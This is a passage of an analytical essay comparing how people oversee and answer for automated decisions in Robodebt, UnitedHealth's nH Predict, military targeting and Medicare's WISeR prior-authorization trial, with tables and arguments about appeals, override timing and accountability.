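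Appeals helped the people who filed them but almost no one else. An automated error usually affects thousands of cases, and a family can win at a tribunal without making the agency correct the same error in other families' cases.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023. Unlike the recipients and their lawyers, the commission could compel ministers and officials to give evidence. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that officials had left the legal problem out of the 2015 cabinet proposal, and that Scott Morrison, the minister who presented it and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving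 debt notices, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected about A$750 million of that. It repaid the money it had collected and cancelled the outstanding debts. A class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million, averaging less than A$300 each. After the commission uncovered evidence of what officials knew, the claimants' lawyers reopened the matter, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. This additional settlement is the clearest evidence in the three cases that a good investigation can change what victims receive.

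Personal penalties were lighter. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total. It could not punish those who had left, and the others received penalties short of dismissal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission. After its inspector criticised how it had handled that decision, it reconsidered and opened an investigation in February 2025.

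### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The healthcare case concerns an insurer. Insurers don't treat patients, but a patient with no savings may have to go without care that the insurer won't pay for. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a tool called nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to predict how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital, by comparing them with a database of about six million earlier patients. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older people with government money.

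One of the two was Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, although his muscles were still weak, and his family then spent about US$150,000 on care before he died the following year. The lawsuit alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and knew the tool was wrong 90 per cent of the time.

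UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. According to the company, staff use the prediction as a guide when they tell families and care homes what kind of help a patient may need. It says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that doctors make any denials. It also says the lawsuit has no merit.

The 90 per cent figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 successes. Nobody has independently reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere between 0.18 and 99.98 per cent. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which suggests that 90 per cent is too high for denials overall. But some patients with strong cases may be too frail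 to appeal, especially when their therapy has just stopped.

How the company used the prediction matters more than the prediction's error rate. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted length, and later within 1 per cent. If the target applied to each patient, a predicted stay of 17 days left a margin of about four hours. Even a good model cannot predict recovery that precisely, and any estimate of a typical stay will be too short for many patients. Case managers under such a target might have little practical freedom to disagree with the prediction, even if they were formally allowed to.

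The case managers and the company doctors who signed denials could have caught a wrong prediction. The therapists who saw the patient every day knew the patient best, but they worked for the care home and had no power over the payment. STAT also described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old whom another insurer had assessed with the same tool. The tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and the insurer cut off payment on the 17th day, although her notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A judge later ordered the insurer to pay for more than three weeks of further care, but by then she had spent her savings.

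In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, since the plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Patients suing Cigna have made progress on similar grounds. A company that advertises human review may therefore give its customers a contractual right to it, even where no AI law does.

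The judge's ruling did not establish that any allegation is true. The case does not appear to have reached trial, and no award or settlement for the families has been announced. A Senate subcommittee carried out the main investigation outside the courts. It reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare had refused 22.7 per cent of requests for post-acute care in 2022, up from 10.9 per cent in 2020. Those figures cover requests to start care, so they do not measure how often care ended too soon because of nH Predict. The agency that runs Medicare has told insurers that a predicted length of stay alone cannot justify ending coverage.

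### A bedside case

The healthcare case is a 2013 overdose at a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco. Robert Wachter, a physician there, reconstructed it in his book *The Digital Doctor* from interviews with those involved. The overdose involved ordinary prescribing software, but it is the best substitute because there seems to be no equally well-documented case in which a machine-learning system misled a clinician at the bedside and investigators then traced what each person had done.

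A doctor wanted to give a 16-year-old boy one 160-milligram tablet of an antibiotic. She typed 160, but the field was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, so the software ordered 6,176 milligrams, or 38½ tablets. It showed her an overdose alert, but she dismissed it, as doctors there dismissed many needless alerts every day. A pharmacist dismissed another. A robot packed the tablets. A nurse thought the number strange and scanned them with a barcode reader, which confirmed they matched the order. The boy took them all and had a seizure, but survived.

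Three trained people could have stopped the dose. Two of them clicked past a warning, but the alert for a dose 39 times too high looked much like the alerts for trivial excesses. The barcode check compared the tablets only with the mistaken order. Outsiders can learn from the case because the hospital examined the whole sequence of events and let Wachter publish it. Any compensation for the family appears to have stayed private.

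### The three cases side by side

| | Minab | Robodebt | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design choice that mattered | Analyst's note not linked to the target database; old records still usable | Annual income divided by 26; officials' checks removed | Allegedly, staff targets tied to a predicted length of stay |
| Who could have caught the error | Analysts, targeting officers, commanders | Department lawyers, officials, ministers | Case managers and company doctors |
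| Who took the blame | Iran, AI, analysts, commanders and Hegseth, depending on the speaker | At first the recipients, later ministers and senior officials | The company, which denies the claims |
| Who investigated | A general whose report is unpublished; a UN mission | Courts, an ombudsman and a Royal Commission | Journalists, a Senate subcommittee and a court |
| What the victims received | No announced compensation | Refunds, cancelled debts and two settlements | No announced award or settlement |

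These cases became well known because the harm was large and someone exposed it, so they are not evidence of how often such systems fail. Nobody publishes a count of the schools that reviewers removed from target lists, or of the patients who got home safely with the help of a prediction.

The three cases also can't show that people working without the software would have done better. In 1999, long before Maven existed, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. The quality of the evidence also varies. A Royal Commission tested witnesses under oath, while most of what is known about Minab comes from leaks, and about nH Predict from one side of a lawsuit. Because each sector has only one main case, differences between countries, or between a few unusually good or bad managers, could easily be mistaken for differences between medicine, government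 and war.

The difference in elapsed time also distorts the comparison. Barely nine months have passed since the Minab strike, and Australian ministers were still defending Robodebt nine months after its full launch in mid-2016.

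## Which arrangements carry over between sectors and which do not

Every safeguard depends on some of the conditions under which people decide. An appeal, for instance, needs time and a decision that somebody can still change. Comparing these conditions therefore helps more than relying on three well-known failures, which can't show which safeguards suit which kind of decision.

| | Clinical care | Benefits | Military strikes |
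|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes in an emergency, days for a screening scan | Days or weeks, though caseloads can leave seconds | Seconds in air defence, days or longer for a planned strike |
| Reversibility | Some errors; not a death | The agency can repay money but not undo an eviction | None for the dead |
| Meant to benefit the affected person? | Yes | Partly; officials also protect public money | No |
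| Consent | Usually required | People choose to apply, but not the rules | None |
| Opponent trying to deceive the system | Rarely | Some fraudulent claimants | Almost always |
| Feedback on errors | Fairly good | Mostly from people who appeal | Poor |
| Secrecy | Patients can usually see their own records | Fraud indicators are often secret | Most of the file is classified |
| What the overseer owes | Independent judgement for the patient | Obedience to the statute | Obedience to lawful orders |

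The sectors differ more than the table shows in how much they learn about their mistakes. A radiology department usually learns about both kinds of mistake, because a biopsy exposes a false alarm and a missed tumour eventually makes the patient ill. A benefits agency hears from some of the people it wrongly refused, but people it wrongly paid have no reason to complain. After a strike, an armed force can see that it destroyed the building but may never find out who was inside.

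Because of the difference in the last row, the three professions can override software on different grounds. A doctor may reject the software's advice because she thinks something else would be better for this patient. An official can reject a score because it misapplies the statute, but not because she finds the statute too harsh or too generous. An officer must obey lawful orders, refuse clearly unlawful ones, and apply rules of engagement written by others. Giving officials a doctor's freedom would therefore let them replace the law with their own views, including their prejudices.

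### Medical consent outside medicine

Before an operation, a doctor has to explain the risks and the alternatives, and a competent patient can refuse. Consent works here because the operation is supposed to help the patient, who can compare it with another treatment or with none. Even in medicine, consent has limits, since doctors treat unconscious patients without it and a signed form does not excuse negligence.

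A doctor's duty to explain carries over to a benefits agency more easily than a patient's right to refuse. The agency could ask claimants to let a model score their claims, but a family that needs the money for rent can hardly say no. EU data protection law discourages public authorities from relying on consent for this reason. A real choice would require an alternative, such as an official who decides just as quickly without the score. People making fraudulent claims would choose that official too, so the agency would need another way to check those claims, perhaps through random audits.

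In targeting, even the explanation is mostly impossible. The law of war requires attackers to give civilians effective advance warning of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it, but a warning gives them no right to refuse the attack. People who stay behind are still civilians and have not accepted the risk in the way a surgical patient has. Some are too old, ill or frightened to leave.

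### Approving weapons like medical devices

The maker of a medical device shows a regulator how well the device works for a stated purpose, and reports serious harm once it is on sale. Armed forces could borrow parts of this by writing down which targets and surroundings a system is meant for, and by testing it on cases its maker has not seen.

Test results would not stay valid for as long in the military as in a hospital, because the enemy can change what the system sees. Suppose an area contains 100 missile launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries, and the system flags 90 of the launchers and 50 of the lorries. About 64 per cent of its alarms are correct. The enemy then sets out 200 decoys that fool the system as often as real launchers do, so it flags 180 of them. Now only 28 per cent of its alarms are correct, although the software has not changed. A hospital's patients also change over time,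 but tumours do not adapt to the detector. Approval for a weapon would therefore need an expiry date, and the tests would need to include people paid to try to fool the system.

Monitoring after approval is even harder for the military to copy. It relies on doctors and patients who notice harm and can report it to a body outside the company. Survivors of a strike rarely know what software the attackers used. The state would also be judging a product it had ordered and used itself. The closest substitute is a testing office that reports to the legislature as well as to the defence minister, as the Pentagon's operational testing office does.

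### Appeals when there is no time

An appeal lets the affected person supply facts that the decision-maker did not have. For example, a family often knows better than the official whether its income figure is out of date. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system, so this contribution is easy to overlook.

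A patient whose circulation is failing cannot wait for a tribunal, so any review has to happen during treatment. Under Martha's Rule, named after a 13-year-old girl who died of sepsis, many English hospitals let patients and relatives call for an urgent review by a separate team if they think staff have missed a deterioration. This provides the most useful parts of an appeal, new information and a new reviewer, without a formal hearing.

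An armed force cannot offer a hearing to the people in a building it plans to strike without alerting the enemy. Hospitals, schools and aid agencies can send their coordinates to the force in advance and ask to be put on a no-strike list. That helps only if planners consult the list, and some organisations fear that a hostile force would use the coordinates to attack them. A family in an ordinary flat has nobody to register it. An appeal after the strike can establish the facts and perhaps win compensation, but it comes too late to save anyone, so someone inside the headquarters would have to argue on the family's behalf beforehand.

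### Command responsibility for hospital and agency heads

People who run hospitals and agencies seldom answer personally for errors several levels below them. The military doctrine of command responsibility reaches superiors who should have known, but as criminal law it would hardly ever apply in hospitals, because a doctor who trusts a wrong score has not usually committed a crime. Hospital managers also have less control over their staff than generals do, since a chief executive should not tell a doctor what to diagnose.

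The reasoning works better as a rule of employment. Suppose a test with planted errors shows that an agency's reviewers miss half of them, and the agency's head keeps the system running unchanged for another year. A minister could dismiss her for that without proving that any individual official did wrong. As with commanders, the rule would have to cover heads who skip the test. It would also need some way to apply to heads who have left, since Australia could not discipline former officials over Robodebt.

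### Reporting mistakes without blame

American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Many hospitals have adopted similar ideas. The approach suits slips that only the person who made them would know about.

In Robodebt, by contrast, government lawyers and a tribunal member had already pointed out the central error, so more reports to the same managers would probably have achieved little. An agency needs someone outside the department, such as an ombudsman, to read the reports, and it should have to reopen every case with the same fault. The protection should not cover ministers who knowingly choose an unlawful policy.

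Armed forces already keep safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones after many aircraft accidents. This is harder to do for strikes, because states have a duty to investigate and punish war crimes and cannot promise immunity to someone who may have committed one. Learning without blame can also look like impunity. Dan Summers, writing in War on the Rocks in 2026, uses the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 as an example of how militaries learn from targeting failures. The review reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed, but the Pentagon punished nobody for the strike, which had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

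Near misses are a better place to begin. An analyst who takes a school off a target list has hurt nobody, and she can explain in a report how the school got on the list. Units could share such reports with each other without making them public.

### Santoro's case against the last-minute override

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argued in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. He therefore disagrees with the many policies that call for more human approval as the stakes rise. In ordinary public services, people can see errors and revisit decisions. In a crisis, they have less time and less information. In combat, time is shortest and a mistake may be final, so he thinks control belongs mainly at the design stage.

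Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one, and who have to judge it by its movements and timing. If those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, he argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a tired soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. Any rule will miss some threats or kill some civilians, and he wants the people responsible for doctrine and rules of engagement to decide in advance how to balance those risks. Operators would step in when they saw signs that the whole system was failing, without second-guessing each target.

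He would also spread accountability to designers, buyers and senior leaders, in degrees that military law already recognises. An engineer who followed established protocols in good faith would answer differently from one who ignored a known fault. A procurement officer who skipped the checks would be in a worse position than one who carried them out. This is more promising than stretching command responsibility, because it judges people on their own work.

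Santoro is right that nobody should decide under fire how to balance different kinds of error. His point about novelty is less convincing, because a soldier may know something that the model doesn't, such as a colleague's radio message that children just got into the van. Santoro allows for this, since he rejects only an override by someone who is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. An armed force can often change that second condition by giving the operator another source of information.

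Systemic failure is also difficult to watch for, because one misclassified school among 1,000 targets would not look like a change in the overall pattern. Settings chosen calmly in advance may not last either, as the reported changes to Lavender's threshold suggest.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, shares Santoro's doubts about adding a person only at the end, and notes that people defer to machines more under pressure. She proposes examining human choices throughout a system's life, from research and testing to evaluation after use. That seems safer than relying mainly on the designers, who can also be wrong or rushed.

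### A platoon leader's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, draws nearly the opposite lesson from a wrong order he gave during a firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

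Ramos accepts that software might have helped him by comparing the sources and flagging contradictions. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause errors. He opposes them in close ground combat, where soldiers have to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road, for example, could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

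Ramos's story is in tension with his conclusion. He had elite soldiers, air support and several sources of information, but his judgement failed under pressure, much as Santoro would expect. The story better supports using software to look for reasons to doubt. Ramos also shows how quickly a person can take responsibility, which avoids a dispute about who decided. But that does not help the wounded, and an army could also name a responsible commander for an autonomous weapon. Neither Ramos nor Santoro compares the error rates of people and machines in the same kind of fight, so their disagreement about close combat remains unresolved.

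### Redesigning review at headquarters

Summers writes about software that helps a headquarters choose targets. He notes that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the widely reported pace in the war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision, and he concludes that existing reviews cannot keep up. But 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes, which equals the time per decision only if one team reviews every strike in turn. Twenty teams would have almost 29 minutes for each decision, and staff can check many targets before a war begins. Commanders therefore have more control over the pace of review than his figure implies.

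Summers proposes using AI to challenge its own side's recommendations. It could find relevant precedents, flag the concerns of allies, and act as a "red team" that tests each target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. He acknowledges that software may already have filtered the options a commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning takes up the time it was meant to save. A red team that used the same data would also repeat the same mistakes, such as the Minab record that listed the school as part of a naval base.

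British targeting doctrine, as Summers describes it, separates the legal question "could we strike it" from the policy question "should we?" He imagines an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is in secret ceasefire talks, which his death would almost certainly end. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. Designers could not have decided before the war whether to strike him. This case is a stronger objection to Santoro than the novelty of the white van, because the people at headquarters know about the talks and the targeting software may not have that information.

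### Stakes or time?

Santoro's ranking runs from public services through crises to war. It works less well within each sector, where decisions with equally high stakes can allow very different amounts of time to decide.

| Decision | Time | What else the overseer can check | How useful a last-minute override is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening scan | Minutes, and days for a second reader | Earlier scans, the patient's history | Very, if she can spot the system's errors |
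| Possible sepsis in an emergency department | Minutes | The patient in front of her | Fairly |
| Cardiac arrest in a public place | Seconds | Very little | Hardly at all |
| Refusal of a benefit | Days, if the agency has enough staff | Payslips, a telephone call | Very |
| Planned strike | Days or longer | A recent image, other intelligence | Very |
| Air defence | Seconds | Perhaps a radio call | Rarely |

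The public defibrillator is the best medical example for Santoro. It analyses the heart rhythm and gives a shock only if it finds a rhythm that a shock can treat. A frightened passer-by cannot override it, and shouldn't be able to. Makers can test the device on recorded heart rhythms, and nobody is trying to deceive it. Air defence allows just as little time, but it involves an opponent. Designers deal with this partly by letting the system act only within narrow limits that people set in advance, though the Patriot's attacks on allied aircraft show that those limits can also be wrong.

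An emergency physician may have only two minutes, but she often has a little more evidence, because she can see that a patient is grey and confused even when the sepsis score is low. A planned strike is closer to the screening scan than to air defence, because somebody usually has time to gather independent evidence, such as the recent photograph that would have shown the school at Minab.

The stakes alone are therefore a poor guide to whether an override will work. That depends more on whether reviewers have time and independent evidence, and the organisation controls some of both. An agency that appoints too few reviewers, for example, creates the time pressure they work under.

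### Medicare's WISeR trial

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, involves both healthcare and government. A doctor decides what a patient needs, and a public body decides whether to pay. Traditional Medicare used to require advance approval for only a few services. In January 2026 it began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial in six states. Private contractors in the trial use AI to help review more than a dozen treatments, including steroid injections for back pain.

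Medicare has good reason to check some of these bills. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in traditional Medicare, including paperwork errors as well as fraud, at $34.0 billion in 2026, or 7.3 per cent of its payments. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that spending on skin substitutes for wounds, which WISeR covers, rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years.

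In a trial aimed at non-urgent care, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lets software approve a request on its own but requires a clinician to review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with another clinician. This favours the patient, since a wrong approval wastes money while a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain. One contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would approve everything automatically until its software was ready, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency.

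### A correct refusal that harms the patient

Each refused request involves two clinicians with different duties. The treating doctor must use her own judgement about what will help the patient. The reviewer works for the contractor, according to a CMS fact sheet, and decides whether the request meets Medicare's coverage rules. If Medicare covers another injection only when the last one helped for three months, and it helped for ten weeks, the reviewer is right to refuse, but the doctor may still be right to want the injection.

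CMS audits whether contractors' decisions match the coverage rules, so this refusal would pass. The agency also plans to monitor broad outcomes such as emergency visits and deaths, but those cannot show whether this patient should have had the injection. What happened to her is a matter for clinical accountability, since administrative accountability covers only whether Medicare treated her request like everyone else's.

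The doctor can go ahead without approval, but Medicare will then deny the claim and the patient may have to pay. The regional companies that process claims have to follow the contractor's decision. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims to the contractors. If the patient gets worse while she waits, she will ask her doctor for an explanation, although the doctor could not get the treatment paid for.

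The right of appeal remains, but it starts only after Medicare has denied a bill. A patient usually has to have the treatment first and risk the cost, so someone without savings may never be able to appeal. The trial has also weakened consent. Mary Langley, a 70-year-old in Oklahoma, told HPPR that she paid more for traditional Medicare because she did not want to be "at the mercy of private insurance companies" (*As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews*, 2026). The government then changed the program she had chosen. It describes the trial as voluntary, which is true for the contractors, but GAO found doctors' participation "largely involuntary".

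### Paying for refusals

The contractors earn a share of what the refused treatments would have cost. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that they lose the payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or the patient wins an appeal. Medicare's actuary warned that the contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a post from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the trial. CMS also cuts the pay of contractors with low scores for accuracy and speed, but only by 5 to 10 per cent, EFF found.

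A hypothetical example shows how weakly the quality score deters careless refusals. Suppose each treatment costs $1,000 and the contractor keeps 20 per cent of the cost of each one it refuses. A careful contractor correctly refuses 80 requests and earns 80 × $200 = $16,000. A careless one refuses the same 80 and another 20 that it should have approved. Half of those 20 requests later succeed, so it is paid for 90 refusals, and its low score cuts each payment by a tenth. It earns 90 × $180 = $16,200. The quality score alone would therefore not prevent carelessness, though carelessness may still be unprofitable in practice because handling the extra resubmissions costs money and CMS can withhold payment or end the contract.

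The first results do not show whether the trial is working. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, use of the injections fell by 15.0 per cent and use of the other services by 19.5 per cent, relative to other states. One of the researchers said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so an auditor and a doctor could disagree about whether the fall represents a saving or untreated pain.

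Contractors in Texas initially approved 62 per cent of requests, rising to 84 per cent after human review, compared with 92 per cent in private Medicare plans nationally, according to a Washington Post analysis summarised by the sleep doctors' association AASM. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that a CMS official said the agency expected some difference at the outset. Another official expected approvals to rise as doctors learned what paperwork to send. If so, some of the early refusals reflected doctors' unfamiliarity with the paperwork more than the merits of the treatments.

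CMS held the contractors to account quickly. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, it had sent warning letters to four of the six by the end of March, citing backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. But patients had no part in that exchange, and the letters became public only in October, through EFF's lawsuit. Congress also has a check on the trial, because the temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December.

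A planning document that EFF obtained discusses adding more urgent services, including air ambulances and cancer treatment. One request in the current trial went unanswered for 83 days, and a patient who needs an air ambulance can't wait to resubmit a request. Even patients with back pain should be able to take a disputed refusal to a reviewer with no financial stake before treatment. That reviewer would still need to know whether to follow the coverage rules or the patient's needs when the two conflict. Congress should make that choice, because it decides what Medicare pays for and answers to both patients and taxpayers.
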